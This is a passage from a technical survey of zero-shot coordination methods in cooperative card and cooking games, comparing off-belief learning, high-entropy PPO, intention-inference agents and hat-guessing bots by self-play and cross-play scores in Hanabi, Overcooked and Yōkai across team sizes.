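To compute each target, the program runs the policy network for *n* − 1 teammates and once more for the player's next turn. It repeats this on every turn of every game, because each turn has its own sampled hand. Hu and colleagues used three graphics processors for ordinary training and needed one or two more just to run the belief model.

The belief model's task doesn't grow in the same way, because it still covers only one player's hand. But its errors may matter more, because more teammates respond to the sampled hand in a longer rollout, so an unlikely sample can distort more of the simulated play. Nobody has measured this effect in teams of different sizes.

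Another weakness affects teams of every size. The belief model trains on games played by π₀, but the program uses it on games played by π₁, which reach different situations. *Off-Team Learning* (Cui, Hu and colleagues, 2022) identifies this mismatch as a problem for OBL and proposes a way to train a more accurate belief model. It adds that any neural policy can face a similar mismatch when it plays with an unfamiliar partner.

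### Building up levels

With random play as π₀, OBL produces a policy that relies only on grounded information. Hu and colleagues call this policy level 1. They then use it as the new reference policy, training a belief model on its games and using that model to train level 2. Level 3 uses level 2 as its reference policy, and so on.

The level-1 policy names a card's colour first if that is more likely to leave the teammate with a playable card, and its rank first otherwise. This choice conveys information beyond the hint's literal content. The level-2 belief model learns the pattern, so the level-2 policy can act on it. If a level-2 agent sees a teammate avoid a move that looks good, it also infers that the teammate probably knows a reason not to make it. Each level adds one step of such reasoning, and separate training runs should add the same step because they start from the same lower-level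 policy.

At level 1, agents know both the colour and the rank of more than 60% of the cards they play. For about 28%, they know only the rank, usually when the card is safe in any colour it could still have. At higher levels, they play more cards on partial information and rely about equally on colour and rank, much as human players do.

The proof that the policy is unique assumes exact calculation, but small errors can build up from level to level. In the cat-and-dog game, Hu and colleagues found that the higher OBL levels began to differ between runs because some situations rarely occur during training. For instance, a level-1 Alice almost always removes the barrier, so a level-2 Bob has little evidence about what the light means.

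### Scores with two and three players

Hu and colleagues compared four levels of OBL with SAD, other-play, which randomly relabels the colours during training, and K-level, a cognitive-hierarchy method. They also paired each agent with Clone Bot, a network trained to imitate people using 240,954 two-player games and 113,900 three-player games from the website Board Game Arena. A game scores zero if the players lose their third life.

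| Method | 2 players: self-play | 2 players: cross-play | 2 players: with Clone Bot | 3 players: self-play | 3 players: cross-play | 3 players: with Clone Bot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 | 0.83 | not tested | not tested | not tested |
| K-level | 16.97 | 17.17 | 13.03 | not tested | not tested | not tested |
| Other-play | 24.14 | 21.77 | 8.55 | 23.98 | 17.36 | 12.18 |
| OBL, level 1 | 20.92 | 20.85 | 13.56 | 20.52 | 20.41 | 13.10 |
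| OBL, level 2 | 23.41 | 23.24 | 16.03 | 22.71 | 22.50 | 14.09 |
| OBL, level 3 | 23.93 | 23.68 | 16.54 | 23.19 | 22.85 | 13.96 |
| OBL, level 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 | 16.76 | 23.38 | 23.02 | 13.88 |

Level-1 teams can earn almost 21 points without any conventions. Level 4 scores about as much as other-play in self-play, but its score drops much less in cross-play. Other-play agents can still invent conventions that don't depend on colour. The SAD figures come from the older agents with mixed network designs, so they aren't directly comparable with the rest.

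The three-player results are good evidence that OBL's advantage holds with three players. Hu and colleagues used the hardest cross-play test, in which all three players come from different training runs. Other-play scored 2.37 points lower in cross-play than in self-play with two players, and 6.62 points lower with three. Level-4 OBL scored 0.34 points lower with two players and 0.36 points lower with three.

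When paired with Clone Bot, off-belief learning had a much smaller advantage over other-play in three-player games. Level 4 beat other-play by 8.21 points with two players but by only 1.70 with three, and going beyond level 2 no longer helped. Clone Bot itself is probably part of the reason, since it averaged 21.01 with copies of itself in two-player games and 17.46 in three-player games. The three-player test was also easier for other-play, because in half the seatings two copies of the same agent played with one Clone Bot and shared conventions with each other.

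Higher levels of OBL don't improve play with every partner. Hu and colleagues also tested two-player teams in which the partner was a "Rank Bot", which mostly names ranks to mark playable cards, or a "Color Bot", which mostly names colours. From level 2 to level 4, OBL's score with the Color Bot rose from 18.74 to 21.78, while its score with the Rank Bot fell from 15.99 to 14.46. Although OBL's conventions are consistent between runs, they still suit some unfamiliar partners better than others.

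### Stronger human-like partners

Clone Bot makes mistakes that people would not, especially in situations missing from its data. Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025), in *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, built more reliable substitutes for human players. They trained networks to imitate 101,096 two-player and 46,525 three-player games from the website hanab.live, then improved them through self-play, with a penalty for moving away from the imitated style. In three-player games, the networks scored zero about 70% of the time before self-play and less than 0.5% of the time after it.

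Each tested agent played 1,000 games with these partners. Level-4 OBL had the highest average among the two-player agents, 21.04, although it had never learned from human games. The best method that used the small public set of human games averaged 19.41, other-play 13.91, and an ordinary self-play learner 10.16. The human-like agents averaged 22.76 with one another. OBL predicted people's moves less accurately than the human-like agents did, with a prediction error of 1.33 on held-out human games compared with their 0.54. An agent can evidently cooperate well with human-like partners without predicting their moves closely.

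Dizdarević and colleagues also ran the three-player test, but they had no trained three-player OBL agent. The best score was 14.62, from DeepSeek-R1, a language model that received a description of the players' conventions and played only 100 games. The human-like agents themselves averaged 20.86, so a better method could score much higher. All the human-like agents learned from players who follow one family of conventions, which leaves open how OBL would do with people who play differently.

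### The reimplementation and its cost

Forkel and colleagues later rebuilt OBL with a policy-gradient learner instead of the original Q-learning. The table compares the results of each version at its highest level, including the two-player score of Cui and colleagues' corrected method.

| Version | Players | Level | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2 | 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 |
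| With a corrected belief model | 2 | 5 | not reported | 24.30 |
| Reimplementation | 2 | 6 | 24.35 | 24.30 |
| Original | 3 | 4 | 23.38 | 23.02 |
| Reimplementation | 3 | 4 | 24.48 | 24.47 |

With three players, cross-play improved by 1.45 points and came within 0.01 of self-play. These scores are close to the best possible average, which is a little under 25 because some deals make a perfect game impossible. OBL therefore has no difficulty left that is specific to three players, at least when everyone trained with the same algorithm. Forkel and colleagues trained only four agents in each case, so the three-player average comes from four overlapping trios, and its small margin of error is only a rough estimate. They also matched these scores with learners that have no belief module.

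They did not run OBL with four or five players because it needed too much computing. One seed took more than 240 hours on a single L40S GPU, whether training six levels with two players or four levels with three. The two-player runs used 35 billion game steps and the three-player runs 25 billion, which fits the expectation that each step takes more computing with more players.

An ordinary learner in the same study needed more than 60 hours per seed with three players and more than 100 with five. If OBL's training time grew at the same rate, four levels with five players would take roughly 400 hours per seed, and longer rollouts could add to this. A strict cross-play test with five players requires at least five separately trained agents, or about 2,000 hours in total. That is a lot of compute for a university group, but a large laboratory could easily manage it.

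### Adapting to a partner by inferring intentions

OBL fixes an agent's conventions before it meets its partners, but Hu and colleagues note that people also adapt to one another during a game. The method also assumes that players take turns. If two players must press the same one of two buttons at the same time, OBL works like self-play and can settle on either button. Designers can put the moves in an artificial order and hide them until everyone has moved, but the order they choose may change the policy, and five players can be ordered in 120 ways.

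In Overcooked, where two cooks move at the same time, researchers have instead trained agents to infer what a partner intends. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* describes a system that starts with ten practice partners, each trained with different random bonuses so that their habits differ. The program sorts partners into groups according to how well they play together:

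similarity of *A* and *B* = (score of *A* with *B*'s partner + score of *B* with *A*'s partner) / (score of *A* with its own partner + score of *B* with its own partner)

If *A* and *B* each score 200 with their own partners and 100 in each mixed pair, the similarity is 0.5. The program then trains a specialist to cooperate with each group.

To choose a specialist during a game, the system uses one intention network for each group and another trained on all the groups. Each network estimates the probability of each of 44 possible intentions, such as putting an onion in a particular pot. In training, the correct intention is the next such action the partner takes. The system picks the specialist whose group network's predictions have been closest to the general network's so far, and it can switch specialists at every step.

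In tests with ten unfamiliar partners, the system was compared with a single agent trained with all ten practice partners. It did at least as well in six of seven kitchens when the cooks could see everything, and in all seven when their view was limited. Removing either the grouping or the intention networks lowered the score. The choice of intentions mattered less, since using 11 or 6 broader intentions, or just the partner's six basic actions, gave similar results. On the hardest kitchen, the system's advantage over the single agent grew as the number of practice partners rose from 5 to 75, which suggests that a single agent has trouble learning to adapt to many partners at once.

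*Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (Yang, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) studies cooks who often lose sight of each other. The agent has a separate recurrent network that estimates where its partner is and what the partner will do, in the next few steps and over the longer term. This network learns only from prediction losses, while the agent learns from reward how to use the network's output. The agent practices with partners from a generative model that learned from the combined views of both cooks.

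In a version of Overcooked where each cook sees only a 5 × 5 area, the agent scored 402.3 with 12 unfamiliar partners, against 349.6 and 325.9 for two methods that also generate practice partners. In one layout of a similar burrito-making game, Yang and colleagues added the components step by step:

| Components | Score |
|---|---|
| Neither improved practice partners nor belief networks | 163.3 |
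| Improved practice partners only | 181.6 |
| Belief networks only | 183.1 |
| Improved practice partners, with beliefs about actions | 211.0 |
| Improved practice partners, with beliefs about location | 213.2 |
| Everything | 249.0 |

Yang and colleagues also switched off the signal from the belief network in a trained agent. Its choices changed most soon after the partner went out of sight, and its score fell most with partners who were often out of sight. This is direct evidence that the agent uses its beliefs, which scores alone can't provide. The test may overstate the value of those beliefs, because the agent had learned to rely on the signal and had no chance to adjust. In another test, 66 people each played the burrito game with three agents. They scored highest with this agent and ranked it first most often.

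Language models can also benefit from representing a partner's reasoning. *ToM2Vec* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to do this internally. Its average Overcooked score rose by 12.0 points over the untrained model, and by 17.3 points when it played with GPT-5.4, a partner it had not trained with. It also beat models prompted to consider their partner's intentions and models trained to write out the partner's reasoning, so extra training alone doesn't explain the gain.

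In these Overcooked experiments the agent had a single partner to interpret. Yang and colleagues also used a mining game from Melting Pot, a collection of multi-agent tests, but set it up for two players. The method that chooses a specialist would be harder to use with a larger team. With three groups of partners, it needs three specialists for one teammate, but two teammates can come from nine combinations of groups and four teammates from 81. Designers could reduce this number by ignoring which teammate belongs to which group, but the agent would still have to work out which teammate's behaviour caused what it saw.

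## Comparisons with learners that have no belief module

Off-belief learning (OBL) needs a belief model, copied games and several levels of training. Forkel and colleagues compared their version of OBL with plain learners, which have a memory but no belief module. In Hanabi, the plain learners cooperated with unfamiliar partners trained by the same algorithm at least as well as OBL did. They did much worse with partners that imitate people, so whether a belief module is worthwhile depends on the partners.

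### Training with more randomness

The plain learners use independent PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a policy-gradient method in which each player learns from its own history and the team's score. Like many methods of this kind, it includes a bonus for acting randomly. Entropy measures the randomness:

H(*h*) = −Σ π(*a* | *h*) log π(*a* | *h*)

It is zero if the agent always takes the same action after history *h*, and highest if every action is equally likely. At each update, the learner moves its policy in the direction

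∇(expected score) + α × (expected sum of ∇H(*h*) over the turns of the game)

The entropy coefficient α sets the weight of the bonus. Forkel and colleagues tried much larger coefficients than usual. After training, they had each agent always take its most probable action.

Their game with three actions shows why this helps. The first two actions pay 2 if the players match and −2 if they don't, while the third gives both players 1 whatever the partner does. With a small entropy coefficient, if one player leans slightly towards the first action, that action becomes more valuable to the other, and the lean grows until both always choose it. In other training runs, they end up with the second action. The entropy bonus pulls the probabilities back together, and above a coefficient somewhere between 1.0 and 1.2 it stops the lean from growing. At 1.2, each player chooses each of the first two actions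 28% of the time and the third 44% of the time, and the pair averages only 0.69 points. If each player instead always takes its most likely action, both choose the third and score 1 with any partner trained in the same way.

Forkel and colleagues prove that in every Dec-POMDP, with any number of players, every starting point leads to the same joint policy once the entropy coefficient is large enough. That policy treats interchangeable options, such as the colours in Hanabi, alike. The intuition is that entropy has a single peak, at completely random play, while each private convention is a separate peak in the expected score. A large enough entropy bonus smooths these peaks into one.

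The proof covers an idealised learner that stores a separate set of probabilities for every possible history and follows the exact gradient in infinitely small steps. An earlier version of the paper extended the result to ordinary training, with noisy estimates and steps of finite size, but Forkel and colleagues found a mistake in that part of the proof. They still expect the extended result to be true.

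At the policy where the idealised learner stops, the action probabilities are

π(*a* | *h*) = exp(Q(*h*, *a*)/α) / Σ exp(Q(*h*, *a*′)/α)

where Q(*h*, *a*) is the expected score after the action if everyone follows π. By this formula, an action worth 0.1 points less than the best one gets about a seventh of its probability when α is 0.05, and about 1/22,000 when α is 0.01. The most probable action is always the one with the highest Q, so removing the randomness keeps the learner's judgement of which action is best.

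OBL's policy has the same form, with its temperature in place of α, but its Q is computed as if the reference policy had produced all past moves. A high-entropy agent interprets past moves correctly, but its teammates often act at random, so each move is weaker evidence about what the teammate saw. Both methods make it harder for an arbitrary signal to acquire a strong meaning early in training.

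The type of bonus also matters, because some algorithms also reward an agent for reaching situations in which it can act randomly later. Forkel and colleagues added a second round to the three-action game, open only to pairs that scored 2 in the first round. The second round has ten actions, none of which has any effect. An agent that seeks future randomness then has an incentive to settle on the first or second action, and a larger coefficient strengthens that incentive. PPO avoids this problem because its bonus counts only the agent's current choice.

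### Games in which high entropy fails

The randomness that prevents private conventions also makes teammates unreliable during training. In the cat-and-dog game, high-entropy learners find the best strategy for playing with strangers, in which Alice gives up 3 points to let Bob see the animal. Forkel and colleagues then raised this penalty to 8 points. Showing Bob the animal is still the best choice with a stranger, because it scores 2 points and ending the game scores 1.

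By the formula above, at a coefficient of 8.1, a Bob who can see the animal names it 71% of the time, declines to guess 23% of the time and names the wrong animal 6% of the time, which earns 6.7 points on average. Showing him the animal therefore nets 3.7 points when doing so deducts 3, but −1.3 when it deducts 8, so in the second case Alice ends the game instead. With a lower coefficient Bob is more reliable, but the players develop incompatible light signals. None of the coefficients that Forkel and colleagues tried produced the best strategy.

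OBL should handle this version, because its agents can avoid private codes without playing randomly. At a low temperature, a level-1 Alice expects Bob to name the animal almost every time, so showing it to him is worth about 2 to her.

This weakness could grow with team size. If a move works only when every teammate responds correctly, and each does so 90% of the time during training, it succeeds 90% of the time with one teammate and 66% of the time with four. High entropy may therefore discourage moves that depend on several teammates. Nobody has tested this directly.

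In other tasks, treating interchangeable options alike isn't enough to coordinate. In *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026), Benintendi, Ruhdorfer and colleagues had two agents try to pick the same card out of five. High-entropy PPO never beat chance in cross-play, even with entropy coefficients up to 100,000. Their method shows each agent where its partner is directing its visual attention, and uses an extra loss to train the agent to match its partner's future focus. It scored 0.82 out of 1 in cross-play, but fell to chance when either the partner's attention or the extra loss was removed.

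That comparison is uneven, because the plain learner received no information about its partner and had no way to agree on a card. In two more complex two-player games, high-entropy PPO did better than ordinary PPO but still scored lower in cross-play than in self-play. In one of them, a version of Overcooked, high-entropy PPO's best cross-play average was 125.3 (standard error 14.4), against 132.2 for the method with shared attention, so the difference could be due to chance.

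### Hanabi scores with two to five players

Forkel and colleagues chose an entropy coefficient of 0.05 for Hanabi with two to four players and 0.08 with five. They compared an ordinary recurrent network with the public-private network that OBL uses, whose memory takes in only public events. They trained four runs for each setting, or five with five players, and in cross-play each player came from a different run. The low-entropy learner uses a coefficient of 0.01 and the ordinary network.

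| Players | Low entropy: self-play | Low entropy: cross-play | High entropy, ordinary network: cross-play | High entropy, public-private network: self-play | High entropy, public-private network: cross-play | OBL: cross-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 24.51 | 15.45 | 24.45 | 24.49 | 24.46 | 24.30 |
| 3 | 24.76 | 3.57 | 24.28 | 24.66 | 24.55 | 24.47 |
| 4 | 24.59 | 0.31 | 24.10 | 24.55 | 24.30 | not tested |
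| 5 | 24.09 | 0.32 | 21.27 | 23.73 | 23.59 | not tested |

The best plain learner beat OBL by 0.16 points with two players and 0.08 with three. These margins are too small to matter in play, but a two-player run of the plain learner took more than 40 hours, compared with more than 240 for six levels of OBL. Only the plain learners have been trained with four and five players. With the public-private network, the plain learners' cross-play score stayed within 0.25 points of their self-play score at every team size.

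The cross-play averages for the largest teams are less certain than they look. With four runs and four seats, every four-player team contained the same four agents in a different order, and every five-player team likewise contained the same five agents. The results therefore don't show how much the averages would change with a new set of runs.

The choice of network made no difference with two players, but the public-private network added 0.27 points with three, 0.20 with four and 2.32 with five. This network has no belief module, since nothing trains it to estimate hidden cards or another player's beliefs. Its design does use the distinction behind the public belief, between information common to everyone and private information, which may help more when there are more teammates to follow. The five-player gain is partly due to the ordinary network training badly, with a self-play average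 of only 23.32.

In two-player games, networks without memory, which saw only the latest observation, needed a much higher coefficient before separately trained agents could cooperate. Forkel and colleagues suggest that an agent without memory has to convey more with each move, and so depends on more specialised conventions.

### How mismatched conventions add up

The low-entropy learners scored well in self-play at every team size, but their average cross-play score fell from 15.45 with two players to about 0.3 with four or five. Some of this drop occurs because larger teams have more pairs of players whose conventions can differ. Two players form one pair, three form 3, four form 6 and five form 10. Suppose a team gets its full self-play score if every pair shares a convention, and zero otherwise. The two-player result then implies that two players from different runs share a convention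 63% of the time.

| Players | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs that must match | 1 | 3 | 6 | 10 |
| Score predicted from the two-player result | 15.45 | 6.2 | 1.5 | 0.2 |
| Actual cross-play score | 15.45 | 3.57 | 0.31 | 0.32 |

This crude model predicts the general shape correctly, but with three and four players the real scores fell faster than it predicts. One likely reason is that a team has three lives however many players it has, so mistakes by every mismatched pair use up the same three lives. Larger teams may also learn more specialised conventions, because each hint has to convey more. With four or more players, the scores are already so close to zero that a further loss can't be seen.

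With a larger entropy coefficient and the same ordinary network, the four-player cross-play average rose from 0.31 to 24.10, so adding players doesn't inevitably cause this collapse. Testing with only two players would lead one to badly underestimate the problem, since a score of 15.45 looks like partial success.

### Play with human-like bots

Agents trained in separate runs of the same algorithm are unusually easy partners for one another. *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues, 2026) paired the trained two-player agents of Hu and colleagues and of Forkel and colleagues with two kinds of outside partner. One is a set of human-like bots, the networks that Dizdarević and colleagues trained on human games. The other is the Will-Hanabi bot, a program from the Hanabi community that follows a written set of beginners' conventions called H-group Level 1.

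| Agent | Cross-play with the same algorithm | With human-like bots | With the Will-Hanabi bot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-entropy PPO | 15.63 | 13.60 | 3.96 |
| High-entropy PPO | 24.43 | 11.64 | 4.41 |
| Original OBL, level 4 | 23.76 | 19.70 | 5.19 |
| OBL with PPO, level 6 | 24.32 | 14.92 | 5.56 |

High-entropy PPO improved cross-play between training runs by almost 9 points but did not improve play with the human-like bots. Its average score with the bots was lower than low-entropy PPO's, though the low-entropy runs varied so much that this could be chance. The high-entropy runs hardly varied, with a standard error of 0.09. They had all reached much the same policy, which worked poorly with these bots.

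The belief-based methods did better. The PPO-based OBL beat high-entropy PPO by 3.3 points, which is the fairest comparison because Forkel and colleagues trained both with the same basic algorithm. The original OBL was ahead by 8.1 points. OBL probably helps because its conventions start from the literal meaning of hints and add one step of reasoning at a time, which is similar to how people reason. A high-entropy learner also reaches a single convention, but nothing in its training makes that convention resemble the human one.

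Even so, the two versions of OBL differ by 4.8 points, which is more than the gap between the PPO-based version and the learner with no belief module. The two versions use different learning algorithms, numbers of levels and training details, and Chirra and colleagues did not separate the effects of these differences. The extra levels may be one cause, because Hu and colleagues had already found that some partners did worse with higher levels of OBL.

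All four agents scored below 6 with the Will-Hanabi bot, which averages 21.05 with copies of itself. OBL's advantage almost disappears with this strict partner. The human-like bots may be more forgiving. Dizdarević and colleagues point out that players on hanab.live mix and adapt many H-group techniques, so their games contain a variety of styles. The human-like bots' networks also use the whole history and can respond to an unexpected move as if the partner follows another convention, whereas the Will-Hanabi bot keeps to its rules.

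A learner can also move closer to human conventions without a belief module. Chirra and colleagues trained a high-entropy PPO learner with an extra loss, weighted at 0.2, that pulled its choices towards those of a program a language model had written from a description of the H-group conventions. The resulting agent averaged 21.75 with the human-like bots and 21.97 with the Will-Hanabi bot, and still scored 24.14 in cross-play with other runs. Unlike OBL, this learner was given the partner's conventions, so its scores show what is possible when the conventions are known in advance.

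All of these tests used two players. Nobody has paired high-entropy PPO with the three-player human-like bots, and no such bots exist for four or five players. The best large-team results for learners without a belief module therefore come from the kind of test in which those learners look strongest.

### Sensitivity to implementation details

Two groups that agree on an algorithm will still write different code, but most cross-play tests change only the random seed. *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* (Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues, 2026) tests whether these differences in code matter for other-play, which relabels colours or other interchangeable features during training. It uses PPO in Yōkai, another cooperative card game.

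Wolski and colleagues wrote 22 versions of the same algorithm, which differed in details such as the type and depth of the network, the initial weights, how the learning rate changes and the discount on later rewards. They trained each version eight times, discarded 11 versions whose agents averaged less than 5 points in self-play, and paired the agents from the rest.

Agents from the same version averaged 4.89 points together (95% confidence interval 4.61 to 5.17), and agents from different versions averaged 4.85 (4.75 to 4.94). There was no sign that changing these details hurts cooperation, which supports the usual practice of varying only the seed, at least for other-play.

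The test may still understate the differences between independent teams, because one group wrote all 22 versions and kept only those that worked well. Wolski and colleagues also didn't test high-entropy PPO, OBL or Hanabi. Forkel and colleagues provide some evidence on high-entropy PPO. They found that two-player Hanabi agents trained with different entropy coefficients played almost perfectly together if both coefficients were high and close to each other. But the two versions of OBL performed differently with human-like bots, so details that make no difference among similar agents can matter a great deal to a different kind of partner.

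Comparisons also need several runs. In one of the Yōkai versions, three of the eight runs produced noticeably weaker agents. If a test pairs every run with every other, a few bad runs appear in a large share of the pairs and can make the whole method look bad.

### One agent for every team size

Most Hanabi agents work only with a fixed number of players, because the size of the network's input and the list of possible actions both depend on that number. Sudhakar, Nekoei and colleagues (2025) avoided this in *A Generalist Hanabi Agent* by describing the game in words. Their agent, R3D2, reads a text that lists the tokens, the stacks, the teammates' hands and what it knows about its own hand, so an extra player adds only a few lines.

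The actions are also text, such as "reveal blue 2". A small language model and a recurrent memory turn the observations into a list of numbers *f*(*h*), and a similar network turns each legal action into a list *g*(*a*). The value of an action depends on how well the two match:

Q(*h*, *a*) = *f*(*h*) · *g*(*a*)

R3D2 has no belief module and trains by ordinary self-play. Its network can score 20 actions with two players or 48 with five. Sudhakar and colleagues trained a separate version for each team size, and another on two-, three-, four- and five-player games at once. The mixed version had the same total training as each of the separate ones.

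In two-player games, R3D2 scored about as well with agents from other training runs as with itself, even though nothing in its training discourages private conventions. With three, four and five players, it scored above 15 in both self-play and cross-play. Ordinary Q-learning and other-play had higher self-play scores in these larger games but did poorly in cross-play. As the team grew, R3D2's scores fell and the gap between its self-play and cross-play scores widened. Sudhakar and colleagues attribute the widening gap to the larger number of unfamiliar players.

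The version trained on every team size performed about as well as the specialists. It was a better partner in five-player games, while the specialist was better in two-player games. Agents could also join teams of sizes they had not trained on. Agents trained in larger games were generally more capable than those trained in smaller ones, so practice with more players seems to teach skills that carry over.

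Much of this appears to come from how the agent represents the game. When two situations differ only in the colours, their text descriptions differ by only a few words, whereas the usual lists of bits look unrelated. An agent that read the text but had a fixed list of actions cooperated better with strangers than the standard learner, but worse than R3D2. The network's structure can thus partly replace the belief tracking used in other methods. However, R3D2 scores far below high-entropy PPO with larger teams. Sudhakar and colleagues also trained only three runs per method, too few to form a five-player team of strangers from one setting.

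### Hat-guessing bots

For years, the strongest Hanabi programs for three or more players were handwritten bots that never learned anything. They use hat-coding, also known as hat-guessing, a trick from a puzzle in which each person sees every hat except their own. *How to Make the Perfect Fireworks Display* (2015) applies it to Hanabi by treating each player's hand as a hat with one of eight "colours":

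| Number | Advice to the player |
|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2, 3 | Play the first, second, third or fourth card |
| 4, 5, 6, 7 | Discard the first, second, third or fourth card |

A fixed list of rules assigns each hand a number, so everyone who can see a hand agrees on its number. To give a hint in a five-player game, Ann adds up the numbers of her four teammates' hands and takes the remainder after division by eight. If the remainder is 0, 1, 2 or 3, she names a rank to the first, second, third or fourth player on her left. If it is 4 to 7, she names a colour to one of them.

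Suppose that Bob, Carl, Dana and Eve sit to Ann's left in that order, and their hands have the numbers 0, 4, 0 and 2. The sum is 6, so Ann names a colour to Dana, the third player. Each teammate subtracts the numbers they can see:

| Player | Numbers they see on the other three | Calculation | Advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bob | 4, 0, 2 | 6 − 6 = 0 | Play the first card |
| Carl | 0, 0, 2 | 6 − 2 = 4 | Discard the first card |
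| Dana | 0, 4, 2 | 6 − 6 = 0 | Play the first card |
| Eve | 0, 4, 0 | 6 − 4 = 2 | Play the third card |

If a result is negative, the player adds eight. Ann has used one hint token to give four people individual advice, whichever colour she names. Nobody has to work out what she was thinking, because the code fixes the meaning of her hint in advance.

The benefit grows with team size. With *n* players, this kind of code has 2(*n* − 1) different hints, and all *n* − 1 teammates can read each one.

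| Players | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different hints in the code | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
| Teammates who can decode each hint | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Total bits of advice per hint | 1 | 4 | 7.8 | 12 |

These totals leave out the literal meaning of the hint, which is the main source of information in a two-player game. They show why extra players can make coordination easier. Each teammate already sees almost everything that went into the sum, so each can use the same short message to work out a different missing part.

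Advice is also more likely to go out of date before a player's turn comes in larger teams. If Ann's hint tells both Carl and Dana to play a red 2, Carl plays his, and the team loses a life when Dana plays hers. To reduce this risk, the strategy lets players follow advice to play a card only if nobody has played a card since the hint, or if one player has and the team has made fewer than two mistakes.

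A more advanced strategy in *How to Make the Perfect Fireworks Display* uses the numbers to identify cards. For the card in each hand that is most likely to be playable, the players list every type it could still be, given what everyone knows, and divide the list into eight groups. The hint tells the owner which group the card is in. If a card has 16 possible types and three of them are useless 1s, one group holds those three, six groups hold a single type each, and the last group holds the other seven. A second hint about the same card is always enough to identify it. This strategy reached a perfect score in more than 75% of simulated five-player games, slightly less often than players who cheated by looking at their own cards and followed a simple rule.

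The advanced bot does track a belief, since its list of possible types is a very simple, rough public belief. If Ann holds the yellow 5, her teammates know that they don't have it. But Ann can't be sure what they have inferred from her hand, so the bot ignores this fact when it makes the list. It needs no beliefs about beliefs. Its strength comes mostly from the code.

*Hat-game strategies in Hanabi* (2018) reports that a later hat-guessing bot by Jeff Wu reached perfect scores in about 90% of four-player games. *Is Vanilla Policy Gradient Overlooked?* reports that a hat-guessing bot with SPARTA's search added reached perfect scores in 85.9% of three-player games, 96.4% of four-player games and 95.5% of five-player games. The best two-player agent of the time, a learned agent, did so in 75.9% of games.

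Hat-guessing works only if the players have agreed on the code beforehand, and anyone else would misread almost every hint. Relabelling the colours in training, as other-play does, wouldn't rule out such a code, because the code depends on who receives the hint and whether the hint names a colour or a rank. That may be one reason other-play lost so much more in cross-play with three players than with two. People could learn the code, but few want to. Will, a blogger who plays Hanabi, writes that players typically frown on it for being "too strong" and turning the game into mathematics.

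## Tests in Yōkai, a second cooperative card game

Several methods now play Hanabi almost as well with partners from other training runs as with copies of themselves, so Hanabi scores no longer distinguish them. *The Yōkai Learning Environment* (Ruhdorfer, Bortoletto and colleagues, 2026) tests the same methods on Yōkai, another cooperative card game. Agents from separate runs coordinated much less well there, and no method learned to play the four-player version.

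### The rules of Yōkai

Yōkai is a game for two to four players. The full version has 16 face-down cards, four in each of four colours, laid out in a square. The players win if the cards of each colour form a connected group when the game ends. On each turn, a player does three things:

1. They look privately at two cards.
2. They move one card, keeping all the cards joined together by their sides.
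3. They turn over a hint card, or place a turned-over hint on one of the cards.

A hint shows one or more colours, and once it is placed on a card, nobody may look at or move that card again. Hints don't have to be true, so a player may put a blue-and-green hint on a red card. The other players can see which cards a player looks at, but not their colours.

At the start of a turn, a player may end the game instead. Otherwise it ends when the players have placed every hint. A winning team scores

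5 × (hints still face down) + 2 × (hints turned over but not placed) + (hints placed correctly) − (hints placed wrongly)

and a losing team scores nothing. Most of the experiments use a smaller version with nine cards in three colours. With two players it has four hint cards and lasts at most eight turns. A team that uses up all four hints correctly and wins gets 4 points. If it stops at the start of the seventh turn, with three hints correctly placed and one still face down, it gets 8. Stopping earlier is worth more, but the players then have to rely on what they have inferred about cards they never looked at.

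Suppose Ann looks at two cards, sees that both are blue, and puts them side by side. Bob looks at one and infers that its neighbour is blue too. He then finds the third blue card and moves it next to the pair. Ann has never seen that card, but she can infer that it is blue, because Bob must have understood what her earlier move meant. This is a second-order inference, since it depends on what Bob concluded about the cards.

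Adding players leaves each player with fewer unseen cards in Hanabi but more in nine-card Yōkai, where each player can look at up to eight cards in a two-player game but only six in a four-player game. Yōkai players have to infer the rest from hints and moves, and in larger teams they have more teammates' moves to interpret.

### Scores with two, three and four players

Ruhdorfer and colleagues trained 12 runs of each method for a billion steps and tested them on 5,000 games. To separate coordination from memory, they kept showing each agent the colour of any card it had already looked at, even after the card moved. For Other-Play, they relabelled the colours and also rotated the board differently for each player, so that agents trained together couldn't develop their own convention about what a corner of the board means.

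| Players | Method | Self-play score | Cross-play score | Self-play games won by stopping early | Cross-play games won by stopping early |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Plain PPO | 7.5 | 1.6 | 89% | 18% |
| 2 | High-entropy PPO | 7.5 | 4.1 | 95% | 50% |
| 2 | Other-Play | 6.6 | 4.8 | 84% | 63% |
| 2 | OBL, level 4 | 4.5 | 2.8 | 77% | 53% |
| 2 | OBL, level 5 | 4.8 | 2.5 | 80% | 47% |
| 3 | Plain PPO | 7.8 | 0.2 | 64% | 0% |
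| 3 | High-entropy PPO | 0.9 | 0.9 | 3% | 4% |
| 3 | Other-Play | 3.0 | 1.2 | 27% | 10% |
| 4 | Plain PPO | 0.5 | 0.1 | 3% | 1% |
| 4 | High-entropy PPO | 0.7 | 0.7 | 3% | 2% |
| 4 | Other-Play | 0.2 | 0.1 | 1% | 1% |

In two-player games, agents from different training runs often ended the game too soon. Plain PPO agents won 92% of the games they ended early in self-play, but only 50% in cross-play. They ended games even when their beliefs about the board were wrong. Five people who played 25 two-player games averaged a score of 5.7, higher than any method in cross-play, although the people had to remember the cards themselves. The sample is small, and Ruhdorfer and colleagues present it only as an illustration.

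The ranking also differs from Hanabi, where high-entropy PPO and OBL both did better than Other-Play. Other-Play's lead over high-entropy PPO in Yōkai is smaller than the standard error of the high-entropy score, so it may be chance. Much of Other-Play's success came from rotating the board. With colour relabelling alone, it scored 7.6 in self-play and 2.1 in cross-play, while rotation alone did as well in cross-play as the two combined. Private conventions about where to gather the cards are apparently important in Yōkai, and a designer who considered only colours would have missed them.

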